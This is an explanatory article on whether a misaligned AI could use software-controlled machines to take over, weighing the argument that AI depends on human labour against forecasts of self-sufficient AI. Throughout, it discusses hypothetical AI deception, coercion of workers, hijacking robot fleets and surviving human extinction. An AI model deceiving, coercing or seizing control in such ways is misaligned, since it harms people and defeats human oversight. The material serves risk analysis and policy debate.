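# Software-Controlled Machines as Levers for Misaligned AI

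## Software-controlled machines and the argument that AI depends on people

Cars, drones, factory robots, laboratory instruments and power grid switches increasingly act on commands sent over a network. Today those commands come mostly from owners, operators and fairly simple programs. AI risk researchers ask what would happen if they came from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The outcome that worries them most is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's decisive resources against human wishes. The term includes takeovers that people might survive.

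Many people doubt that AI could take over, because an AI is a program on a chip and needs people to mine metals, build chips, run power stations and repair whatever breaks. This physical bottleneck argument holds that AI cannot take over because those people could refuse to do the work or stop it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, lists a version of this objection, "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?", among those he hears most often. Every machine that acts on software alone is a possible exception to the argument. How much such exceptions matter depends on what the machines can do, who can command them and how long they keep running.

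### What counts as a software-controlled actuator

Engineers call the part of a machine that acts on its surroundings an actuator. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an actuator as a device for moving or controlling a mechanism or system. It turns a source of energy, such as electric current or hydraulic pressure, into motion. Under this definition, the control system can be a fixed mechanical or electronic system, software, or a human. A second NIST definition, written for internet-connected devices, more broadly covers any part of such a device that can change something in the physical world.

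A software-controlled actuator is a device that moves, switches or processes physical things on a command from software. Examples include a robot arm, a car's steering and a circuit breaker, which can disconnect a line from the rest of the power grid. A breaker makes only one small movement, but it can leave a district without electricity.

Machines that fit the definition can differ greatly in how useful they would be to a misaligned AI. For example, software controls every movement of a factory welding arm, but if the factory's control network has no outside connection, an engineer has to load each new program on site. An AI on a distant server could then move the arm only through that engineer or someone else with access to the building.

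A robotaxi that takes remote updates is easier to reach, because its maker can change how it drives without touching it and can send the same change to every other car in the fleet. A fleet is a set of machines that take updates or commands from one management system, the central software that their owner or maker uses to monitor and control them. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 article in his newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee described how control of Waymo's robotaxis is divided. The driving software handles the road, and will sometimes cross a double yellow line to get round a parked vehicle, while Waymo's employees or more traditional programs decide which customers to pick up and how much to charge. Someone who gained control of the booking program could not use it to steer the cars, but might be able to send many of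 them to one street.

In the third case, the AI directs human workers instead of software-controlled machines. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can see what they see and tell them what to do next. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) The workers would need no special training, because the AI would supply the expertise. They would also be far more physically capable than any robot on the market, with sensitive hands, good balance and decades of working life. But the AI would depend on people who could refuse its instructions by taking out their earpieces. Lee thinks a society organised this way would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that the people in it would put up with it.

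### Connection is not command

An outsider usually needs more than a network connection to control a machine. A message has to reach the machine or its management system, which has to accept the sender as authorized to give orders, and the software has to be able to carry out the order. Plenty of connected equipment only sends readings and accepts no instructions, and some machines have built-in limits that no remote message can lift. An attacker who lacks permission needs stolen credentials, a flaw in the software or help from an insider.

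How tightly to restrict access to robots is partly a question of policy. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators could forbid mobile robots to receive wireless signals except from authorised control sources. Regulators could also allow software updates only while a robot is standing still and wired to an authorised charging station, which would stop anyone from rewriting its software in the middle of a job. They present these as options for future rules, not as descriptions of how manufacturers work now, and warn that the options would need careful weighing against practical drawbacks.

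All of this concerns outsiders, but an AI may already have access, because a company that uses an AI system to run its fleet has given that system the credentials. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AI companies might simply put their AIs in charge of robot fleets. Karnofsky likewise expects AI systems to come to operate large numbers of vehicles and robots because it is profitable. Security against intruders does little to protect against a controller that the owner installed. Protection then has to come from limits on what the controller may order and from people who can overrule it.

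### What makes a machine useful as a lever

The power an AI would gain by commanding a type of machine depends on how many of the machines there are, whether they can be commanded remotely, what range of tasks they can do, and how long they can run without human servicing.

The number of machines is the easiest factor to measure and the easiest to misread. Vermeer and colleagues note that millions of robots are in use, and they compare the projected total of mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones with the much smaller US federal civilian and military workforce. That total counts a small camera drone the same as a driverless lorry, so the comparison gives a sense of how many machines officials would have to oversee but very little sense of what those machines could do.

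A raw count of machines leaves out the range of tasks each one can do. The same paper contrasts a hacked Roomba, a robot vacuum, with a hacked humanoid, a roughly human-shaped robot that can work in places and with tools designed for people. The humanoid could do far more harm, so the RAND team wants designers to favour specialised robots and leave out any sensor, joint or computing power that the job does not require. Lee expects cost to push designers in a similar direction. In the Cotra and Lee debate, he argues that for most tasks a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work, and that it is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. For example, the robot doesn't need to walk if a person carries the box of parts to it. If he is right, the market will keep producing large numbers of specialised robots that rely on people to do part of the work.

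A robot's need for servicing is less visible in demonstrations. Lee contrasts a prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days with a human body, which can work for 10, 20 or 30 years with food and rest. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out still depends on the people in that factory, however skilful its software.

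These properties can partly make up for one another. Lee concedes that many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's equipment for them, for instance with bigger knobs, and that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns by continually replacing the broken robots. Remote command is harder to replace. A million welding arms on isolated networks are no use to an AI outside the factories unless it can also win over the people who load the programs.

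### Disrupting, coercing and sustaining

Physical power has at least three uses in a conflict, and they ask for different machines.

To disrupt is to break things or stop them from working. In one of the RAND paper's scenarios, autonomous vehicles block the highways around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach so that emergency services cannot get through. To coerce is to force people to comply. A drone that follows an official from home to work every day could coerce the official without firing a shot, if the official believes worse may come. To sustain is to keep AI's own chips, power and machines working, for example by replacing a failed part in a power station.

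Disruption, coercion, and sustaining AI require different capabilities from machines. A robotaxi can block a highway but cannot repair a substation. A robot arm that moves silicon wafers around a chip factory could help sustain AI for years, but it would not intimidate anyone outside the building. Disruption requires the least, because a large fleet that takes remote commands can do serious damage in an hour, even if every vehicle breaks down the next day. Coercion has to last longer, since people may stop obeying once the machines can no longer threaten them. Sustaining AI is by far the most demanding, because it requires many different skills in many places indefinitely.

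AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes what it takes to keep AI systems running. The specialised processors they run on last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with steps spread around the world and a few key companies at each one. Engineers hold much of the knowledge, which they learned through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. The electricity comes from a grid full of parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements.

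Using machines for one purpose can therefore undermine another. An AI that shut down a regional grid might cut power to the data centres it runs in, and an AI that killed the engineers would lose its supply of chips. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, the lead author of the RAND paper, describes how a small RAND team examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or climate change. The team concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. It would need the last because killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. An AI that took over but left people alive and working would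 not have to meet the fourth condition, so the team's finding that extinction would be very hard to bring about provides only limited reassurance about takeover.

### The physical bottleneck argument, premise by premise

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Taking and keeping control of the world requires physical effects.
2. Nearly all such effects now pass through people.
3. People can refuse to produce those effects, or can stop them.

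Therefore AI cannot take over while this situation lasts.

Few people dispute the first premise. An AI might gain a great deal through money, persuasion or stolen passwords, but it would not control the world's decisive resources unless its power affected who eats, who has electricity and who gets arrested.

The second premise comes in stronger and weaker forms. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing about the coming of AI that operates machines directly, give a strong one: digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands". Taken literally, that is false, since software already steers cars and opens circuit breakers. The weaker form, which replaces "only" with "nearly all", is easier to defend. It is already doubtful for disruption, but for sustaining it comes close to describing the present. A commentary in Asia Times lists mining, refining, chip fabrication, data centre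 construction and robot manufacture among the links that an AI would have to control before it could safely do without humanity, and predicts that AI will need humans as its physical agents for years to come.

The third premise does not distinguish what people can do from what they will do. Workers may not recognise an order as one they should refuse, and those who do may still comply for pay or out of fear. Karnofsky suggests that an AI could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and have them rent servers and property in their own names. The book's website adds that crime bosses have run their empires from prison, and that a language model once drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The parade is weak evidence, though, because turning up for an evening takes little effort, whereas keeping an AI supplied with chips would require skilled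 people to work for years.

AI Impacts argues that an AI that meant to persuade or enslave the people who sustain it would need all of those with the relevant skills, across the globe, which looks much harder than winning over a selected few. So the larger the workforce that the second premise relies on, the stronger the third premise is. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of humans. If automation cut that number to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain the AI, and the power to refuse would protect much less even though a few people were still indispensable.

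The conclusion also holds only "while this situation lasts", and the premises don't establish how long that will be. Disagreement about the argument is therefore partly about timing, and three views have emerged.

- The view that AI will depend on human labour for decades accepts all three premises and expects the second to stay true for a long time.
- The view that robots could replace human labour within about ten years accepts the second premise as a description of today and denies that it will last, since Cotra thinks it more likely than not that "self-sufficient AI", able to go on making copies of itself if every human died, will exist by early 2036.
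- The view that AI could take control while it still depends on people rejects the third premise as a safeguard, because an AI could deceive, pay or threaten the people it needs, and it also doubts the second where disruption is concerned, as in RAND's warning that an adversary could hijack robots in large numbers.

One person can hold more than one of these views. Cotra, whose forecast is the main basis for the second, also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while humans still did key physical tasks for them.

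## The view that AI will depend on human labour for decades

People who expect AI to need human workers for decades claim that an AI that killed those workers today would also destroy itself, and that machines will be slow to replace them. The first claim is easier to defend because it mostly describes how power stations, data centres and chip factories run now. Most of the disagreement is about the second, which is a forecast.

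### Why killing everyone would be self-defeating

An AI Impacts essay starts with a scenario Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2022, in which losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The essay accepts that an AI might manage this and considers what would happen to the AI afterwards. The electricity would probably fail first. Even if it didn't, the AI's processors would wear out within five to seven years with nobody left to make new ones, so the AI would stop running too.

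AI Impacts concedes that a sufficiently clever AI might work out how to do all those jobs itself. But the AI could not be confident of this until it had tried, and if it killed everyone before trying, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as human ones would greatly reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still could not run a chip factory without learning how.

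The AI could practise beforehand, but people might notice. AI Impacts thinks it would be much harder to tell whether a superintelligent AI was lying about its goals than whether it was making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. However, companies may hand over these jobs because automation is profitable, and the AI would then practise openly and with permission. AI Impacts does consider that people might ask an AI to show it can rebuild itself, for example by designing self-copying space probes, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. A chipmaker's request for an AI to cover the night shift would seem much less alarming, even though it would also give the AI practice.

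The argument also applies only to an AI that cares whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI with long-term goals would care, because it has to exist to pursue them, and that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. An AI might still destroy humanity and itself together, as some murderers kill themselves along with their victims. AI Impacts considers this a real problem, but a smaller one than an AI that kills to gain power.

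One reader complained in the comments that the essay never considers the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. The reader accepted that an AI would still need people for some time after acting against them, and thought the interesting question was how long. The complaint seems fair. An AI could stockpile processors and spare parts in advance, or switch off most of its chips and use them to replace the others as they failed. These measures might extend the five to seven years considerably, but they would do little to keep an unattended power station running.

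### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his three-person team at RAND started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

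The team first considered nuclear war. They expected people to survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. Humans are too numerous and spread out to target directly, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would send up less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Engineered pathogens worried the RAND team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, but an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could neither establish that this scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*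 (2025).

The third scenario was deliberate global heating, or malicious geoengineering. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But much more potent greenhouse gases exist, and the team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the team's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute to it.

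RAND says an AI would need four things, two of which relate directly to human labour: control of the key physical systems and survival without human maintainers. In the pathogen scenario, an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to make and spread the pathogen. As people died, the infrastructure the AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down", so it would lose its power and its helpers while isolated survivors were still alive.

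The geoengineering scenario fits this pattern less well. The gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped running. The Sociable reports three capabilities for this scenario: large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the intention to cause extinction. It does not list surviving without maintainers. Human labour would still be an obstacle before the attack, because the AI would have to get an enormous industrial project past the people working on it and past international monitoring, but at that stage it could still use deception. After the attack, an AI that did not aim to survive would no longer need people.

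RAND's results are therefore stronger evidence that extinction is hard to cause than that AI's dependence on people prevents it. The study also examined only three methods, mostly one at a time. RAND notes that a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if someone launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

### Why machines may be slow to take over the work

How long AI needs human workers depends on how fast machines can learn the jobs that keep it running and then take them over. Timothy B. Lee is pessimistic about this because of his reporting on robots that already worked. In his debate with Ajeya Cotra, published by Asterisk in 2026, he describes visiting George Mason University six years earlier, where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with a box on wheels that travelled at four miles an hour. It seemed to work well, and he wrote that such robots looked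 about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

Lee can't say exactly why, but he does not think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He guesses that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, and had to pay people to maintain them, in a business with thin margins. These problems are routine and solvable, but together they can take years to solve, and an observer can learn almost nothing about them from a demonstration of a robot delivering lunch.

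Waymo's robotaxis were slow to arrive for a different reason. Lee says that ten years ago the software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and observers tried to extrapolate to 99.99%, but the last fraction of a percent was very hard to predict. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but the company still needs years to build factories and win regulatory approval before most taxis are driverless.

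Lee applies both lessons to humanoid robots. He accepts that once a factory is producing a good design, costs fall fairly predictably each time production doubles, but he thinks no similar curve predicts when a fragile prototype will become cheap to maintain. Cotra and Lee disagree about how far current robots are from a usable design. Lee thinks that even after someone builds a prototype with all the relevant human abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable robots.

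The prototype could itself be a long way off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's robot hands have the sensors they need, and *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gives his estimate that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. If robots need a new research idea, adding his range to Lee's gives 20 to 40 years. The sum is crude, because the stages can overlap and the research may already be well under way, but it shows how someone can forecast a long wait without assuming that anything is impossible.

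Both estimates draw on periods when people did the engineering and companies expanded only when it was profitable. Far more capable AI might shorten the research, and a government that urgently wanted robots might accept the losses that held Starship back. Lee also uses only two companies as examples. They are good evidence that a working machine can spread slowly, but weaker evidence of how slowly robots would spread under very different conditions.

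### Scattered jobs and undocumented know-how

Even a good robot has to be where the work is. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawling under buildings to connect it. A machine might do 99% of such a job and need a person for the rest. If AI's supply chain needs a resource from a mine in Chile, that person has to be at the mine, so an AI could not run the world's industry with a small group of loyal workers gathered in one town.

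This is why Lee rejects Cotra's suggestion that a population of AIs might one day need only thousands of human workers. He isn't sure of the right number, but allows that it could be millions or hundreds of millions. The scattered jobs matter more to his case than the average level of automation, because a mine that is 99% automated still stops if nobody can do the remaining 1%.

A robot in the right place still has to know what to do there. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. Philosophers and economists call this tacit knowledge. The people restarting the factories would have normal hands and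 ordinary intelligence, so the delay would come only from missing knowledge.

The thought experiment is more persuasive about an AI that kills the experts suddenly than about gradual automation, in which the experts could correct the AI while it learned. Cotra expects chipmakers to pay for that kind of training. Lee doubts the incentive, because he suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to deal with faults. Replacing those people would then save some salaries without making the factory run much faster. But he agrees that building more factories would be very profitable, and he says he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

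### Why adoption takes time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more general reason to expect delay. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a guide to their thesis in 2025 that divides the path from a new AI capability to its effect on society into four stages. Developers create the capability, developers build products around it, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI does not necessarily raise it. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. When Narayanan presented *AI as Normal Technology* at a World Bank conference, he said AI's transformative effects would come "over decades".

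Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis covers AI in general and says little about robots, but it seems to apply even more strongly to them. A company can offer new software to hundreds of millions of people overnight, whereas someone has to build, deliver and service every robot. They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For robots, these limits include worn-out motors.

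Some of their evidence is less reassuring than it first appears, because it shows that one product change can end months of slow adoption. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically. Physical barriers will probably be harder to remove, but a manufacturer could use a software update to give new abilities to robots that customers already own.

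In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems become able to build better versions of themselves, known as recursive self-improvement. They also describe the thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction. They say people and institutions can keep some of the limits in place, which means those limits could also be removed.

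### Lee's forecast

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. With 2026 as the starting year, these estimates imply a more than 40% chance that it arrives between 2046 and 2076, and a 30 to 40% chance that it arrives later.

AI might never stop depending on human labour if human bodies have advantages that steel and plastic cannot match. Lee points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Conventional manufacturing also has nothing similar to the way a cut finger heals. He doesn't press the point because he thinks a smart enough AI would probably find a solution, perhaps after decades of work on a different kind of technology.

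Lee describes his view as a strong intuition and finds it hard to quantify. Cotra recalls him writing that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, so his view does not depend on AI remaining unintelligent. He would expect self-sufficiency sooner if companies were making humanoid robots in rapidly growing numbers and the robots were getting cheaper and easier to repair, even if they were still somewhat clumsy. Rapid progress in specialised robots alone would not persuade him, because he expects those robots to keep needing people to work alongside them.

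His forecast is also for self-sufficient AI, which must be able to manage with no people at all. An AI could become dangerous long before it could do that.

### What dependence does and does not prevent

Conquerors rarely kill everyone they conquer. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the army of the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered the next day. Critics of RAND's study argue from cases like this that an AI could gain control with a tiny fraction of the violence that extinction would take. With no deadline, it could then keep people working in the power stations and chip factories while it built robots, and decide later what to do with the people.

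If the critics are right, an AI would have to keep human workers for Lee's 50 years but could take control sooner. The warning sign that AI Impacts describes would also lose its value, since an AI that ruled openly could practise making chips in full view. The critics assume that an AI could win control while people were still able to cut off its supplies, and neither Lee's evidence nor RAND's extinction study settles whether it could.

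AI's dependence on human labour does even less to prevent disruption. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked machines endanger the million people who live or work nearby and disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. The scenario is not a forecast, but the attacker in it does not need to manage without people afterwards. The RAND team adds that trained repair workers might be scarce if robots had taken over many of their jobs. Automation could therefore make people worse at recovering from an attack well before it made AI independent of them.

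Slow adoption reduces the risk somewhat because it leaves fewer machines to hijack, but it does not slow down an attacker once machines are in use. As Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a new technology. For misuse, the paper relies on a different argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and how well society prepares.

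Dependence would also give an AI a motive for coercion. If it needed the engineers at a chip factory, it would want them alive and obedient, and threats against them or their families might make them obey. The engineers' undocumented know-how would give them some protection. An AI that did not know the right settings for a machine could not easily replace the engineer who did, and it might struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault.

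## The view that robots could replace human labour within about ten years

Undocumented know-how protects engineers only while machines can't acquire it. Cotra thinks machines could have both that knowledge and the physical skill to use it by the mid-2030s. She published this forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, during a debate about whether existing models already counted as artificial general intelligence. She thought the term had become too vague to be worth arguing about and proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone.

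### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra's test is whether a population of AI systems could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She defines the population to include the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

To pass the test, the AIs would first have to maintain the power stations, data centres and chips they already had. These all wear out, so robots would need to repair and eventually replace them. An AI that managed only this might outlast humanity, but it would fail the test, which also requires growth. For a while the AIs could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their own software more efficient, but after that they would need more hardware. With today's technology, this means mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building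 new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods the AIs would have to replace materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what people know now.

The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. If an AI could run its whole supply chain but people still built and repaired the power stations, and then everyone died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra accepts deployment as part of the definition because she expects companies to automate as soon as they can, and she wants the forecast to expose disagreement about that.

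Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. By her estimate, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on and grow for centuries. Nobody can run this test, so it may be hard to tell when AI would pass it. She expects an ambiguous period when robots do a lot of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

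### Why Cotra expects it so soon

Manufacturers have built thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main reason is their control software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot designs far more useful without a hardware breakthrough.

Surgical robots provide some support for this view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a human-controlled system that can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. A person supplies the skill, but the machine's mechanics must already be good enough for that task. However, a surgical robot works from a fixed base on something its operator can see, which is very different from finding a loose bolt by touch in a crawl space.

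Lee's doubts about robot hands, which he shares with Rodney Brooks, concern work of that second kind. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, described one reply, which is that robot hands could combine several kinds of sensor instead of copying human touch. Some self-driving cars similarly use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for cameras that can't do everything a human eye can. Cotra has less of an answer to Lee's complaint that robots wear out. Better software might help robots strain their joints less and repair one another, but it can't make a weak elbow motor last for years.

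Cotra asked Lee whether they should extrapolate the production trend if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, ten years of doubling would produce about ten million in total. That would meet her rough requirement of millions of robots for an AI population of reasonable size, but fall well short of the 100 million to a billion that Lee has in mind. The calculation also assumes that today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend, which Lee denies.

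#### Chip demand and the incentive to automate

Starship's delivery robots spread slowly partly because the business was not very profitable, but Cotra expects automating chipmaking to be more profitable. AI companies were already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for many of them, and she did not expect it to expand fast enough to meet demand over the next year or two. She thinks the main benefit of automation would be allowing companies to build more fabs, or chip factories. Collier added that a shortage of trained workers keeps hindering efforts to expand chipmaking in the United States. Robots that could do the work would therefore be worth much more than the salaries they saved.

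Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow adoption suggests that even profitable automation could take decades. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research as fast as they can, and if a supplier were slow to automate, they could try to take over that part of the supply chain. This seems plausible for chip design and perhaps for fabs, but less so for mines and electricity grids, which are further from the AI companies' expertise and often heavily regulated.

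#### Know-how and general learning

Cotra replies to Lee's thought experiment about the vanished semiconductor workers that AIs would already have been training to do their work. Automating those jobs would be profitable, so companies would use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, to teach AIs what the Taiwanese workers know.

Training of this kind makes most sense for valuable tasks that come up often. Collier pointed out that chips depend on thousands of components and materials from the wider economy, and that companies have less incentive to train an AI on each obscure step. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those steps. She compares physical work with intellectual work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI became able to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, through training on a very broad range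 of material. A robot with similarly broad training could face an unfamiliar job, consult the textbooks, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error. It might then handle the last 1% of a job, which Lee expects to need a person.

Physical practice is slower and more expensive than practice on text, so the analogy with language models is suggestive but limited. A robot that learns to repair a chipmaking machine by trial and error might wreck the machine. Cotra's account of how robots would handle unfamiliar work relies heavily on AI getting better at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She wrote in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people at both.

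#### What would change her forecast

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that most predictions of rapid progress in robotics after powerful AI never specify which problems the AI would have to solve. Cotra specifies the milestone but acknowledges that she needs to know more about the hardware, including whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If they could, the remaining problem would be to make it cheaper, but if nobody knows how, the research has to come first.

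In the debate, Cotra also asked for graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. She would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, or if automation failed to take over more of the AI supply chain. She wants someone to map that supply chain and count how many people could disappear today without affecting the AIs.

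However, robots are only one of the routes to self-sufficiency that Cotra considers. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop small, semi-biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks it is hard to give this possibility a very low probability, so a stall in humanoid robots would not completely undermine her forecast, though the forecast would then depend more on a technology that nobody has built.

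### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives a fuller account of how an economy might become self-sufficient. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The note predicts an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. This would follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

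Forethought expects physical growth to start later because physical work is harder to automate. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, takes place entirely on computers and produces a lot of useful data, such as documents and meeting notes. Data about physical tasks is expensive to collect, and robots have to work in messy real-world environments.

Physical growth would also be slower at first. According to Forethought, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. It guesses that robot technology doubles every one to four years. These ranges overlap, so the time it takes to make copies is probably a stronger reason to expect a slower start. A company that trains a powerful AI can soon run millions of copies, but a company that designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to manufacture millions.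 Sufficiently capable designs would therefore have to arrive several years before 2036 for robots to meet Cotra's date.

The note divides the industrial explosion into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AIs advise individual workers and reorganise whole factories, but people still do the physical work.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots gradually take over until people do only the jobs at which they have a strong comparative advantage, and eventually none.
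3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures, including more machines.

Forethought estimates that AI direction could increase physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while the number of manual workers might double as AI displaced people from office jobs. Multiplying these gives twelve, which Forethought rounds down. But multiplying the worker and firm gains may count some productivity twice, because the best firms may do well partly by hiring the best workers.

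An AI could not pass Cotra's test during this stage, however much output grew, because it would still need the workers. It could pass by the end of the second stage. A network of factories could make the parts and machines needed to build another such network, so no individual robot would have to copy itself. Forethought expects many of the first robots to be humanoid, since people designed most existing equipment for human bodies, but thinks that later factories would gain a lot by dropping this constraint.

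*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that growth might then speed up because doubling the number of factories can double output, and output more than doubles if a larger population of AIs also makes the factories more efficient. The paper predicts a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. AIs could shorten this period by designing the robots and managing the people who build them.

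The case for nanotechnology begins with the observation that smaller things are generally quicker to build, and that bacteria reproduce faster than large animals. Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone could soon design ones that make computer chips. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* calls for detailed engineering routes to such technologies and estimates of how much sooner large numbers of AIs could complete them. Without that work, it is very hard to date the third stage.

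Forethought gives good reasons to expect AI's intellectual abilities to develop sooner than its physical ones, but does not establish that robot factories will arrive within Cotra's ten years.

### Could a few machines rebuild from salvage?

Cotra and Forethought both expect automation to spread through a working economy. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would need such automation before killing everyone if it wanted to survive without them. In its scenario, an AI secretly takes over one country and builds robots there until they can support an economy about as large as the world's. The essay suggests this might take around a year, with chip fabs as the main difficulty, but offers no calculation for this estimate.

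Other people think a handful of machines might be enough for AI to become self-sufficient, which could then happen long before robots had taken over most human jobs. One version of this idea appears in the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about the possibility that an AI needing very little computing power could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or months.

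A proponent asked a sceptical commenter to imagine that everyone dies, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. In this scenario, the AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. The robots build more robots from scrap and repair each other. Eventually the AIs break into data centres to get many more chips, and spend as long as they need learning to manufacture new ones.

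The sceptic replied that the power grid would collapse within days and that the AI would lose electricity within two weeks, citing two Reddit threads, one from a forum about surviving zombies. A grid probably would fail quickly without people, but the proponent had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need one. The sceptic then conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, "albeit painfully and slowly". The grid objection therefore works against an AI that needs large data centres, but not one that can run on scattered chips with their own solar panels.

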